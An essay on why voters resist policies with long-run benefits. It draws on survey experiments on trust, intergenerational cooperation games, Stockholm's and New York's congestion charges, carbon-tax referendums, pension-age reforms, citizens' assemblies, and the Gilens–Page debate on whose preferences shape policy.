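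The evidence on trust is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Jacobs and Matthews measured trust with three standard questions. In the first wave, only the question about waste made a difference, while the other two and the combined score did not. Even the waste question mattered clearly only for willingness to pay, not for overall support. Singling it out makes sense because people asked to save will want to know whether the money will still be there, but researchers who try several combinations will sometimes find a pattern by luck. People who trust the government may also differ from other people in ways the study did not measure. Many participants also did not quite believe in the long delay, since half of those who read "40 years" expected the trouble within 20 years.

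A Finnish experiment did not reproduce the result on trust. Christensen and Rapeli (2021) used a conjoint design, in which participants choose between policies whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. In 2019, about 830 Finns made seven choices each. Policies whose benefits would arrive in 5 to 10 years were as popular as those whose benefits would arrive within two. A delay of 20 to 30 years made a policy 3.7 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while a large tax increase reduced its chances by about 19 points. People with high political trust were not significantly more patient than people with low trust. However, only 87 participants had high trust, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

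Less encouragingly, a small tax increase reduced support for a policy by about 7 points if the benefits were 20 to 30 years away, but not if they came early. A tax increase with distant benefits is the closest thing in the experiment to a long-run problem. However, the result only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of many that the researchers checked.

People might also prefer early benefits because they expect to be dead before the late ones arrive. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested this by asking 2,405 people in Britain to choose between imaginary policies for saving lives. If selfishness were the reason, support should fall sharply when a policy pays off after the participant's death, but it didn't. A policy that paid off shortly after the participant's death was 8 points less likely to be chosen than one that paid off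 within their lifetime, and one that paid off long afterwards was about 6 points less likely still. Participants also preferred saving more people later to saving fewer people sooner.

These results count against the earlier assumption that voters value a benefit only if they will live to receive it. But Barnfield's most expensive policy cost £500 million, less than £10 per British adult, and nobody had to pay it.

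### Changing who makes the promise

If doubt is the obstacle, support should rise when a more trusted institution takes charge. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, reported three experiments on representative samples of Americans. The first tested support for adding a few cents a gallon to the petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. According to their summary, *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (2015), support was a third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than if Congress would. They traced the difference to people's confidence that each institution would keep its promises. Conservatives responded most, and their support doubled when local governments were put in charge instead of Congress.

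The other two experiments changed the rules for spending the money. People were more willing to pay if the revenue went into a trust fund, a separate account reserved for one purpose. This held for goods as different as environmental protection and border control. Delegating the decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure people. This is a problem for reformers who favour delegation, because an independent agency may protect a policy from later politicians without necessarily making voters more willing to pay for it.

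Naming a different institution can change more than the credibility of the promise. Many American conservatives prefer local government on principle, and some participants may have assumed that a local programme would spend more of the money near them. Trust funds also attract suspicion. By 2008, critics were calling Social Security's trust fund an accounting fiction.

*Why citizens support (or resist) climate policy* (Clerici, Trantidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which 2,000 Italians preferred climate policies proposed by the EU to those proposed by the Italian state or its regions. In the Finnish experiment, a policy was about 6 points less likely to be chosen if the EU decided it. Italians have tended to trust the EU more than their own government, while Finns trust it much less than their parliament, so both results are consistent with people judging policies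 by the credibility of the institution behind them. The Italians also preferred immediate action to delayed action, which is hard to explain by impatience, since starting sooner usually means paying sooner.

### Does trust cause support?

People who trust the government tend to support long-run policies more. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021) found this in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China, using surveys and experiments on policies to limit global warming or public debt. But this could be because people come to trust a government when they like its policies.

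*Political trust and redistribution preferences* provides the strongest evidence against trust as a cause. It combines four experiments in the United Kingdom with 19 years of data on Swiss residents, and finds that political trust has a negligible effect on how much redistribution people want, even when the experiments succeeded in changing people's trust. Redistribution is not a very close test of trust in long-run promises, because the money can arrive within months and voters can soon see whether the government has kept its word. Kishishita and Matsumoto (2025), in *Political Trust and Preferences for Government Policies*, note that most research has focused on redistribution, and they registered an experiment to compare several kinds of policy.

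For now, the experiments that changed the institution or its rules are better evidence than comparisons between trusting and distrustful people. They also suggest a more practical remedy, because a government can set up a dedicated fund with one law, whereas raising general trust in politics could take decades and might not increase support for the policy.

Distrust can also sustain itself. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why we don't trust politicians (and what this means for democracy)* describes a model in which voters who think politicians are dishonest and institutions weak avoid bold long-term policies. The policies then go untried, so the voters never see evidence that might change their minds. If this is right, doubt could be nearly as hard to overcome as impatience, unless a government can start with a small policy that shows results soon. Such doubt is common. The OECD, whose members are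 mostly rich democracies, found that only 37% of people thought their government was likely to be able to work with businesses, unions and other groups on long-term challenges.

### A pool that passes to strangers

Giving a generous answer in a survey costs nothing. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, had people play a game in which leaving something for later players reduced their own earnings. It works as follows:

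1. Five people, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units. Each can take up to 20.
2. If they take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for another five people. If they take more, it stays empty and every later generation gets nothing.
3. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average.

A fair share is 10 units. A player who takes 20 earns twice as much, and only later players suffer for it. Completely selfish players would therefore empty the pool, and would vote to empty it if they could.

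When people chose individually, 68% of them took 10 units or fewer, but that was not enough to keep most pools full. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a full pool. Two pools lasted to the third generation, and none to the fourth.

Hauser and colleagues then introduced a vote. Each player proposed an amount, and all five received the middle proposal. This time all 20 pools survived until their games ended.

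To see why, suppose cooperators take or propose exactly 10 units, everyone else takes or proposes 20, and groups are formed at random. Under individual choice, one player taking 20 ruins the pool, so it survives only if all five players are cooperators. Under the median vote, it survives with three cooperators, because the median proposal is then 10 units.

| Rule and share of cooperators | Pool survives one generation | Pool survives five generations |
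| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual choice, 68% | 15% | Almost never |
| Median vote, 68% | 81% | 35% |
| Median vote, 88% | 99% | 93% |

The last row matters because the share of cooperators rose to 88% when people voted. Hauser and colleagues attribute this to conditional cooperation: many people will hold back if they know others will too. When people choose individually, they might give up 10 units and see someone else empty the pool anyway. A binding vote removes that risk within their own generation, because everybody gets the same amount.

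Voting failed to save the pool in another version, where three players had to follow the median of their own proposals while the other two took what they liked. If those two took 20 units each, the three voters could take only 3 each if the pool was to survive. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5% did when it bound three players. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of only some countries.

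Voting also worked less well when it required a larger sacrifice. Each time the researchers lowered the safe limit by 10 units, the chance that a generation would sustain the pool fell by about 15 percentage points. Cutting the probability of a next generation by 10 percentage points had a much smaller effect, reducing the survival rate by about 5 points.

*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) replicated the main result with 415 people recruited online. The safe limit was 40 units, but some groups knew only that it was between 30 and 50. With a known limit, generations that voted refilled the pool 88% of the time, compared with 17% for those that did not vote. With an uncertain limit, the figures were 85% and 23%.

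They also used simulations to separate the effect of the median rule from the effect of people knowing they were voting. When the limit was known, random groups of non-voters refilled the pool 19% of the time. Applying the median rule to the same people's choices raised this to 33%, and using the choices of people who knew they were voting raised it to 90%. So most of the improvement came from people behaving differently. When the limit was uncertain, most of the improvement came from the rule, which raised the rate from 8% to 56%, and the change in behaviour raised it further to 78%.

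In both experiments the players voted directly on how much to take, which makes the game more like a referendum than an election. Balmford and colleagues cite earlier research in which elected representatives made the decisions and cooperation fell.

### A negotiator for the future

Another approach gives future people a voice in the discussion. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) had groups of three choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes a version of this game in which the selfish option is worth 3,600 points and the sustainable one 2,700, but each selfish choice takes 900 points off both options for the next generation. Successive generations receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and then nothing if all of them choose the selfish option, but 2,700 each if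 all choose the sustainable one.

In some groups, one of the three members had to negotiate on behalf of an imaginary future generation. Groups with such a negotiator chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without one. The negotiator had no new facts and could not punish anyone. Apparently it was enough to give one member the job of raising the future generation's interests. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, a later experiment with single players, found that people can partly fill this role for themselves.

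The negotiator made up a third of the group, a far larger share than any parliament is likely to reserve for future people. The experimenters also assigned the role, so nobody argued about who deserved it. In a real legislature, parties would compete to appoint the representative of future people and would disagree about what those people want.

People may not care equally about everyone in the future, either. The experiment on ingroup favouritism divided participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Even with so trivial a difference, they treated future players from their own group better than outsiders. Similarly, the Italians in the climate experiment cared about inequality within Italy but showed minimal concern for redistribution between countries. A policy that benefits a country's own descendants may therefore be easier to pass than one that mainly benefits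 people elsewhere.

### What the games leave out

The pool always refilled if the players stayed within the limit. No politician could spend the savings on something else, and no later generation could claim a refund. So the games removed the doubt that Jacobs and Matthews thought was the main obstacle. They are evidence that most people will give something up for strangers in the future when the promise is completely secure, a condition hardly any government can guarantee.

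The sacrifices were also tiny. In the experiment by Balmford and colleagues, a unit was worth 5 cents, so a player who took 8 units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents. They cite research suggesting that the size of the stakes has little effect on how people play, but some of that research used stakes of only $1. The research can't show that a household would accept a loss of several hundred dollars a year for decades. Real votes on costly policies are better evidence of whether people would accept such losses.

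Giving up 10 units also hurt every player equally, greedy or not. No player depended on emptying the pool the way a coal miner's job depends on mining coal. Players who lost the vote had to accept the result. Outside the laboratory, a minority with a lot at stake can hire lobbyists, pay for advertisements that dispute the safe limit, and campaign to repeal the rule after the next election. A harder test would let the losing players spend their earnings on changing the other players' votes.

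## Can policy design and experience win a majority?

In real campaigns, people who expect to lose from a policy do spend money to change other people's votes, and they often succeed. Scholars of policy design still think reformers can win over many majorities that initially oppose a policy, because what voters will accept can change. In their view, support depends on when the policy's costs arrive, who bears them and how politicians explain them, and it may rise once people have lived with the policy.

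### Stockholm's trial

Congestion charges are a useful test because drivers bear an obvious new cost and pollsters have measured opinion before and after the charges began. But they are an easier case than most long-run problems, since traffic improves as soon as the charge begins.

Stockholm adopted its congestion charge in a very undemocratic way. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes how the city's Social Democratic mayor promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls. The Green Party then demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and the mayor had to give way. In *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012), the head of the charging office recalls that local Social Democrats privately thought the plan "the most expensive way ever devised to commit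 political suicide". Opponents were confident they would win a referendum and called for one, and politicians agreed to hold it, but only after the trial.

From January to July 2006, drivers paid up to €2 each time they crossed into or out of the inner city, with a maximum of €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30 to 50%. The city then stopped charging, and traffic returned almost to its old level before the September vote, so voters had seen the streets with and without the charge.

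| Date | Share who would vote for the charge |
| --- | --- |
| Autumn 2004 | 43% |
| Autumn 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| September 2006, actual referendum | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

These figures leave out people who did not know how they would vote. The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support in other years was about three points higher than in the whole county. That difference is far too small to explain the rise.

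The referendum result also depended on who could vote. Some suburbs held their own votes, which had no legal force, and the charge lost when all the votes are added together. But the only suburbs that held votes were those with centre-right majorities where polls showed opposition to the charge, so the total exaggerates the region's opposition. The centre-right parties that won the 2006 election had opposed the charge but reinstated it because they had promised to respect the city's vote.

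### Why opinion moved

Visible benefits are the usual explanation. Many people oppose congestion charges because they think the charges won't work, so a sudden drop in traffic might well change their minds. Hårsman and Quigley (2010), in *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing*, matched Stockholm's referendum results to conditions in each voting district. Support for the charge was higher in districts that saved more travel time or lost less money, although it also closely tracked party loyalties.

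Eliasson doubts that visible benefits explain much of the change in support over time. The share of people who thought the charge reduced congestion rose only a little in 2006, and by 2010 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

Another explanation is that drivers lost less than they had feared. Private car trips across the boundary fell by around 30%, but drivers' own accounts of how they had changed their habits implied a fall of only 5 to 10%. They had apparently made about three-quarters of the reduction without noticing. Drivers who had dreaded major changes to their lives would be relieved to find that they hardly had to make any. Support among drivers who paid often rose from 15% to 53%, but it rose in much the same way among people without cars, who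 had nothing to fear from the charge.

That leaves acceptance of what exists. People may stop resisting something they believe is inevitable, or they may feel losses more strongly than gains. Suppose that a commuter pays €4 a day and saves time worth €3, and that losses weigh twice as much as gains. Introducing the charge feels like

3 − (2 × 4) = −5,

and abolishing it later feels like

4 − (2 × 3) = −2.

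The commuter would oppose the charge before it starts and oppose its abolition afterwards, without learning anything or changing their values.

Börjesson and colleagues add that people may get used to paying for road space, as they pay for parking. They also think that calling the charge an environmental measure helped, because many Swedes will accept some inconvenience for the environment but few will for more efficient use of roads. The revenue mattered less to voters than economists had expected, but it mattered a great deal to politicians, whose parties stopped proposing to abolish the charge once it was part of a large investment package for the region.

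If people accept whatever exists, even a bad policy might gain support, so a rise in support does not prove that a policy is good for them. But people do not always accept an existing policy. Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced a congestion charge in January 2013, and 57% of its voters opposed it in an advisory referendum 20 months later. The council kept the charge because it had already committed the money to a rail tunnel and other projects. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support rose after the launch in both Stockholm and Gothenburg, then fell slightly after officials revised the systems.

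### New York's toll

New York began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in January 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul timed the toll carefully, pausing it in the summer before the November 2024 election and reviving it at a lower price within days of the result (Trotter, 2026, *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*).

| Poll | City voters for and against | State voters for and against |
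| --- | --- | --- |
| Siena, August 2024 | 29%–62% | 22%–59% |
| Siena, December 2024 | 32%–56% | 29%–51% |
| Quinnipiac, early March 2025 | 41%–54% | – |
| Siena, March 2025 | 42%–35% | 33%–40% |
| Siena, May 2025 | – | 39%–41% |
| Siena, June 2025 | – | 37%–44% |

Streetsblog NYC (2024), which supports the toll, described the August figures as a death knell. The Hill's *New York support for congestion pricing rises as Trump moves against policy* reports a sharp recovery by March, but some of it probably comes from the question's wording. The version in the Siena College Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) begins with Hochul's case for the toll and President Trump's case against it, and Siena lists no results for that version before March. In that poll, 16% of state voters were "in the middle". In the same month, Quinnipiac University (2025) still found a majority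 of city voters opposed to the toll.

The wording of the question also made a difference within a single poll. In a survey of 1,203 state voters a few weeks after the launch, only 27% supported the toll and 47% opposed it, Audacy reported, yet 59% wanted Trump to let it continue. The Partnership for New York City (2025), the business group that released the poll, emphasised the 59%. Similarly, in the Quinnipiac poll, 41% of city voters supported the toll and 49% disapproved of Trump's attempt to end it. At least 8% must therefore have tolerated the toll without supporting it.

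Opinion in New York moved toward support for the toll, as it had in Stockholm, but by June 2025 the toll had not won a majority in the state. Views also differed with people's interests. Manhattan residents supported it by 57% to 36% soon after the launch, while suburban voters wanted it eliminated by 58% to 29% in June.

Traffic has improved. According to the MTA, which runs the toll, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a reduction of 11%. Hochul also claims that the air is cleaner, but Komanoff (2026), who supports the toll, argues that it was never about air quality. WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later* reports that the uproar had largely faded by January 2026.

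The toll survived partly because its opponents lacked the power to cancel it. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had acted unlawfully in trying to revoke its approval (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026). Voters then re-elected Hochul in November, and *Election Recap* (Colon, 2026) counts her win and the defeat of several opponents of the toll as victories for public transport. But Hochul may have won in spite of the toll, since the 2025 Siena poll that found 44% of voters against it also had her at least 20 points ahead of each likely Republican opponent.

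### Carbon prices at the ballot

It is harder to win support for carbon prices, because drivers and householders pay at once and see no benefit to the climate. In 2016, Washington State voters rejected a tax that would have started at $15 a ton and returned the money, mainly by cutting the state sales tax by one percentage point and giving credits to low-paid workers. About 41% voted for it. In 2018 they rejected a fee that would have started at the same rate but paid for clean energy, forests and help for affected communities. About 43% voted for it, after opponents, mostly oil companies, had spent more than $31 million.

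Surveys had suggested that most Americans supported a carbon tax. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) examines the gap between those surveys and the votes. Using a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in one place with the change in places that did not have the same experience, the paper estimates that the campaigns reduced support by about 20 percentage points. Opposition to higher energy prices explained why the average precinct voted no, while ideology explained about 90% of the differences between precincts. Conservative areas preferred the 2016 version, which returned the money, and liberal areas preferred the 2018 version, which spent it, so each design gained some voters by losing others.

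If a campaign always reduced support for a carbon tax by 20 points, a proposal would need about 70% support at the start to pass. Two Swiss referendums on climate laws suggest a smaller fall. Several weeks before the June 2021 referendum, the pollster gfs.bern found about 60% support for the law, and 48.4% voted for it. A different law had early support of about 72% and won 59.1% of the vote in June 2023. Support fell by about 12 or 13 points in both cases, but the second law started with enough to pass.

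The 2021 Swiss law would have raised the ceiling on the levy on heating fuels from 120 to 210 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide, allowed a petrol surcharge of up to 12 centimes a litre, and added 30 to 120 francs to air tickets. The 2023 law contained no new taxes. It set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and offered about 2 billion francs over ten years to replace old heating systems, along with money for new technology.

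The contrast fits Pielke's iron law, but the two votes differed in more than policy design. The 2021 vote took place on the same day as votes on two proposals to restrict pesticides, which brought out farmers and other rural voters in large numbers. Turnout was about 60%, compared with 42% in 2023. By 2023, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made dependence on imported gas and oil look dangerous. The policy the Swiss accepted that year still has a cost, because taxpayers will have to fund the subsidies, but that cost was harder to see.

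Washington's voters have since chosen to keep a carbon price that the state legislature passed without a public vote. The 2021 law makes large polluters buy permits, and the first auctions took place in 2023. Opponents blamed it for high petrol prices and forced a vote on repeal in November 2024, but 62% voted to keep it. It helped that the law already paid for buses, ferries and other things that voters would have lost. Its defenders also had much more money than the repeal campaign, whereas in 2018 the opponents of a carbon price had more, so experience may explain only part of the result.

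### Rebates and the end of Canada's consumer charge

Economists often recommend returning the revenue from a carbon tax in equal payments. Poorer households tend to burn less fuel, so most of them should get back more than they pay. A majority might then have a selfish reason to vote for the tax. Canada adopted this design in 2019 for provinces that lacked a sufficient carbon price of their own.

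By 2024 the charge was 80 Canadian dollars a tonne, which added 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol and about 15 cents to a cubic metre of natural gas. A family in Ontario that used 2,000 litres and 2,400 cubic metres would have paid about

(2,000 × 0.176) + (2,400 × 0.1525) = $718

a year directly. A family of four got $1,120 back. Some costs also reached them through the prices of other goods, but the parliamentary budget office calculated that most households received more than they paid, leaving aside wider effects on the economy.

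Few people seem to have seen it that way. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, surveyed Swiss residents as well as Canadians, whom they surveyed five times before, during and after the charge's introduction. Many people in both countries did not know about their rebate, and those who did tended to underestimate it. The Swiss receive theirs as a deduction from health insurance bills, where it is easy to miss.

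The researchers then told some participants the true size of their rebate. This raised support modestly in Switzerland but may have lowered it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. People's beliefs about the rebates depended more on party loyalty than on an informed calculation of what they gained, so better publicity might not have saved the policy.

The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, made "axe the tax" his main slogan. The Liberal government had already weakened its case for the tax in 2023 by giving a three-year exemption to home heating oil, which is used mostly in the Atlantic provinces. When Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025, he set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, and the Liberals won an election four weeks later. British Columbia also ended its consumer tax on 1 April, after 17 years. Both governments kept carbon prices for large industrial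 emitters, whose costs voters rarely see on a bill.

Canada's experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that people get used to any policy that lasts. One possible reason is that the charge rose almost every April, from $20 a tonne in 2019 to $80 in 2024, and the government planned to raise it to $170 by 2030. Stockholm's drivers got used to one price, while Canadians faced a new loss with each increase. Canada also had an opposition party that promised to end the charge, whereas all the main parties in Stockholm had come to accept theirs.

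### Raising the retirement age

A government can delay the cost of a pension reform instead of compensating people for it. In 1983 the US Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, but the change affected nobody who was then over 45. People born in 1938 had to wait two extra months, which they first noticed in about 2003, and only those born in 1960 or later must wait the full two years. The House of Representatives approved the increase by just 228 votes to 202, but no later Congress has reversed it.

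It was a real sacrifice. Americans can still claim a reduced pension at 62, but they now get 70% of the full amount instead of 80%, so the monthly payment is one-eighth smaller. A government that proposed the same cut to new pensions starting next year would presumably face an uproar.

France tried to move much faster. President Macron's government raised the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64, adding three months for each successive birth year. The law took effect in September 2023, less than six months after the government forced it through, so some people about to retire had to work longer. About two-thirds of the public opposed it in polls, and more than a million people marched against it on a single day. Because it lacked a reliable majority, the government used a constitutional power to pass the bill without a final vote in the National Assembly. The government then survived a no-confidence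 motion by nine votes.

Two years later, another minority government needed Socialist support to pass its budget and offered to suspend the reform. Parliament agreed in December 2025, freezing the minimum retirement age at 62 years and nine months until January 2028. The winner of the 2027 presidential election will have to decide what happens next.

The Americans had other advantages besides delay. Their pension fund was months from running out, and a bipartisan commission had negotiated most of the rescue. The package also imposed some immediate costs on current voters, including postponing the inflation increase in pensions by six months. Even so, Denmark's experience suggests that advance notice helps. Denmark ties its pension age to life expectancy, and its parliament voted 81 to 21 in May 2025 to raise the age to 70 in 2040.

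In principle, a government could delay a cost for much longer. If a land tax would reduce the value of a house by $100,000 when it starts, the owner's loss today from a tax that starts in a century is only

$100,000 / 1.05^100 ≈ $760

at a discount rate of 5%. Today's owners would have little reason to fight it. They would have little reason to defend it either, and the owners of the next century could repeal it just before it cost them anything. The American reform was less exposed to this because each new group of pensioners lost only slightly more than the one before. Delay also requires a problem that can wait. A pension shortfall several decades away can, but carbon dioxide emitted during the delay will go on warming the planet.

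Delaying a loss can reduce resistance without producing consent, because people may not notice a distant loss when Parliament approves it. A British law of 1995 set women's pension age to rise from 60 to 65 between 2010 and 2020. Many of the women affected said they learned of this only shortly before they expected to retire, and their campaign for compensation was still going three decades after the law passed.

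### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen largely by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Spending several weekends on the subject may itself lead members to conclusions that the wider public would not reach, and reformers then have to persuade everyone else.

The best-known success is in Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended in 2017 that the country end its constitutional ban on most abortions. Of the members who voted, 64% wanted to allow abortion for any reason. Politicians had avoided the subject for years and had expected more cautious recommendations. A parliamentary committee supported most of them, and in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban.

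The assembly probably changed politicians' minds more than voters'. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had not changed their minds in the previous five years. A majority for reform may therefore have already existed, and the assembly gave politicians the confidence to hold a vote.

The same Irish assembly also considered climate change, and 80% of its members said they would be willing to pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, subject to conditions such as protection for the poorest households. In 2020 parliament scheduled annual increases in the carbon tax, to reach €100 a tonne by 2030. Ireland held no referendum on the increases, so the case is evidence that an assembly can help a government act, but not that it can persuade a majority to vote for higher fuel prices.

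France created its Citizens' Convention on Climate after the "yellow vest" protests forced the government to cancel a fuel tax increase in late 2018. The 150 members produced 149 proposals by June 2020. Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three straight away and his government weakened many others. For example, members wanted to ban domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In early 2021, members rated the government's response 3.3 out of ten on average.

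Even after months of expert evidence, the convention also declined to revive the fuel tax that had caused the protests. The government had given its members no power to put their proposals on a ballot, and once Macron had disowned his promise they could do little except complain. Ireland's assembly had no formal power either, but Ireland cannot amend its constitution without a referendum, so anyone who wanted the change had to ask the voters.

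### Which design features help?

Some of these designs have better evidence behind them than others.

| Design feature | Verdict | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed start | Supported, if the problem can wait | The US pension age rose after 20 years' notice and has stayed up; France gave months, and parliament suspended the rise |
| Trial period | Supported, mainly by one city | Support in Stockholm rose by 19 points during the trial and kept rising afterwards |
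| Compensation through equal cash rebates | Unsupported | Few people noticed the rebates in Canada or Switzerland, and Canada ended its charge |
| Subsidy before tax | Mixed | Swiss voters accepted subsidies after rejecting taxes, but have not since been asked to accept the taxes |
| Earmarked revenue | Mixed | It helped to keep Washington's carbon law and won over politicians in Stockholm, but the 2018 Washington fee still lost |

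The conclusion about rebates applies only to small payments spread across the whole population. Paying a few thousand coal miners enough to retire is different because the miners would notice the money.

Besides being popular, subsidies for clean energy may help governments adopt stricter policies later. Meckling and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2015 that such support creates companies and workers who then have a reason to defend those policies. Many governments that now price carbon subsidised renewable energy first, but this order alone does not show that the subsidies made carbon pricing possible. Governments that care about the climate are likely to do both eventually, and subsidies are the easier place to begin.

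Earmarking looked better in Jacobs and Matthews's survey experiments, but a dedicated fund cannot help much if voters dislike the price or what the money would buy.

A trial would help less with a long-run problem than it did with Stockholm's traffic. In six months of a higher carbon tax, voters would see their fuel bills rise but would see no effect on the climate. They might find that the tax cost them less than they had feared, which would be useful, but they would still have to trust forecasts of its benefits.

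### Cities that stopped before the start

All the evidence that experience raises support comes from places where a policy took effect, but many proposed policies never do. About 74% of voters in Edinburgh rejected a congestion charge in 2005, and about 79% in Greater Manchester did in 2008, before anyone had paid a charge in either place. An earlier plan for New York failed in 2008 when the state Assembly declined to vote on it. In *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, the director of the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) concludes that Edinburgh voted too early.

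That lesson may be right, but Edinburgh could also have been a worse place for a charge. Suppose that ten cities each start with 35% support, and that living with a charge would add 25 points in four of them and nothing in the other six. If politicians can identify those four and launch only there, support will rise to 60% in every city that tries a charge. If all ten launched, the average gain would be 10 points, bringing average support to 45%.

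Stockholm is less open to this objection than most cities, because its leaders did not choose the trial. They expected it to ruin them but went ahead because a small party had leverage over the national government. However, the inner city is largely surrounded by water, so 18 charging points covered it, and most commuters already had a good alternative to driving. The most informative comparison is with Helsinki and Lyon, where Eliasson reports that attitudes resembled Stockholm's before its trial. Factors that usually explain support, such as concern for the environment, had similar effects in all three cities and could not account for Stockholm's higher support. The only difference that could explain it was that Stockholm's residents had lived with a charge for several years.

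## Does majority support decide what governments do?

Stockholm began charging drivers when only about a third of its residents would have voted for the charge, and New York's toll survived polls in which opponents outnumbered supporters. Many popular measures never become law. The first step of the three-step argument is that a democratic government can adopt and keep a policy only with majority support. If governments sometimes act without that support, and often don't act when they have it, a reformer who works only on public opinion may be working on the wrong obstacle.

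### How often majorities get the change they want

The best-known evidence that majorities often lose comes from the United States. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 on whether people favoured or opposed a specific policy change. Gilens and a team of assistants checked whether the federal government made each change within four years.

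For each proposal, Gilens and Page estimated support among middle-income people and among affluent people, who earned more than 90% of the population (about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars). They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against it. The table shows how strongly each of these three measures predicted the outcome, first alone and then with the other two held constant.

| Whose position | Alone | With the other two held constant |
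| --- | --- | --- |
| People with middle incomes | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The estimated effect of average citizens' preferences, 0.03, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The predicted chance of adoption rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, but stayed at about 30% as support among people with middle incomes rose. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, although they often get what they want because affluent people want it too. But the preferences of average citizens, affluent people and interest groups together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so the model leaves out most of what determines whether a proposal is adopted.

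A simpler result from the same data does not depend on the model. The government made about 30% of the changes that a narrow majority of the public wanted, and only about 43% of those that 80% wanted. Some of the failures were delays. For example, Congress did not add prescription drugs to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, when President Clinton proposed it, but did so in 2003.

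### Do the affluent decide instead?

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), reexamined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed with each other on 89.6% of them and disagreed on the other 185.

| Who was in favour | Adopted | Not adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle in favour, affluent against | 20 | 58 |
| Affluent in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 |

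The affluent got their way in 98 of these cases and the middle in 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The affluent did somewhat better at getting changes made. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that only they favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured. But nothing changed in 125 of the 185 cases, so the group that opposed a change usually won. Poor people did worse. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies reports Wlezien's finding that proposals favoured only by the poor succeeded 18.6% of the time.

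The political scientist Peter Enns, who has argued with Gilens about these data for over a decade, pointed out in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that two groups can support each proposal to different degrees but still rank the proposals in the same order. Suppose that 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% and 40%, respectively, want a higher minimum wage. A politician who listened to either group would put schools first. Enns calculated that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed middle-income people and ignored the affluent.

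Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, argued that this defence is inadequate because people who get what they want only when someone richer also wants it have no protection when the two disagree. He added that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income people to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this gap came from about 5% of the data, and that treating the two groups equally would have changed only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

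Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, makes a deeper criticism. To find out whom politicians follow, Gilens's earlier work had looked only at proposals on which income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points, and this can hide a group's influence. In this invented example, an extra 20 points of support among the poor always raises the chance of adoption by 10 points, and at 50% support there are equal numbers of both kinds of proposal.

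| Share of the poor in favour | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of adoption if the rich like the proposal more | 35% | 45% | – |
| Chance of adoption if the poor like it more | – | 25% | 35% |
| Chance for all proposals together | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Anyone who saw only the last row would conclude that politicians ignore the poor. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The gap between the first two rows may still reflect an advantage for the rich, or for interest groups and billionaires who happen to agree with them.

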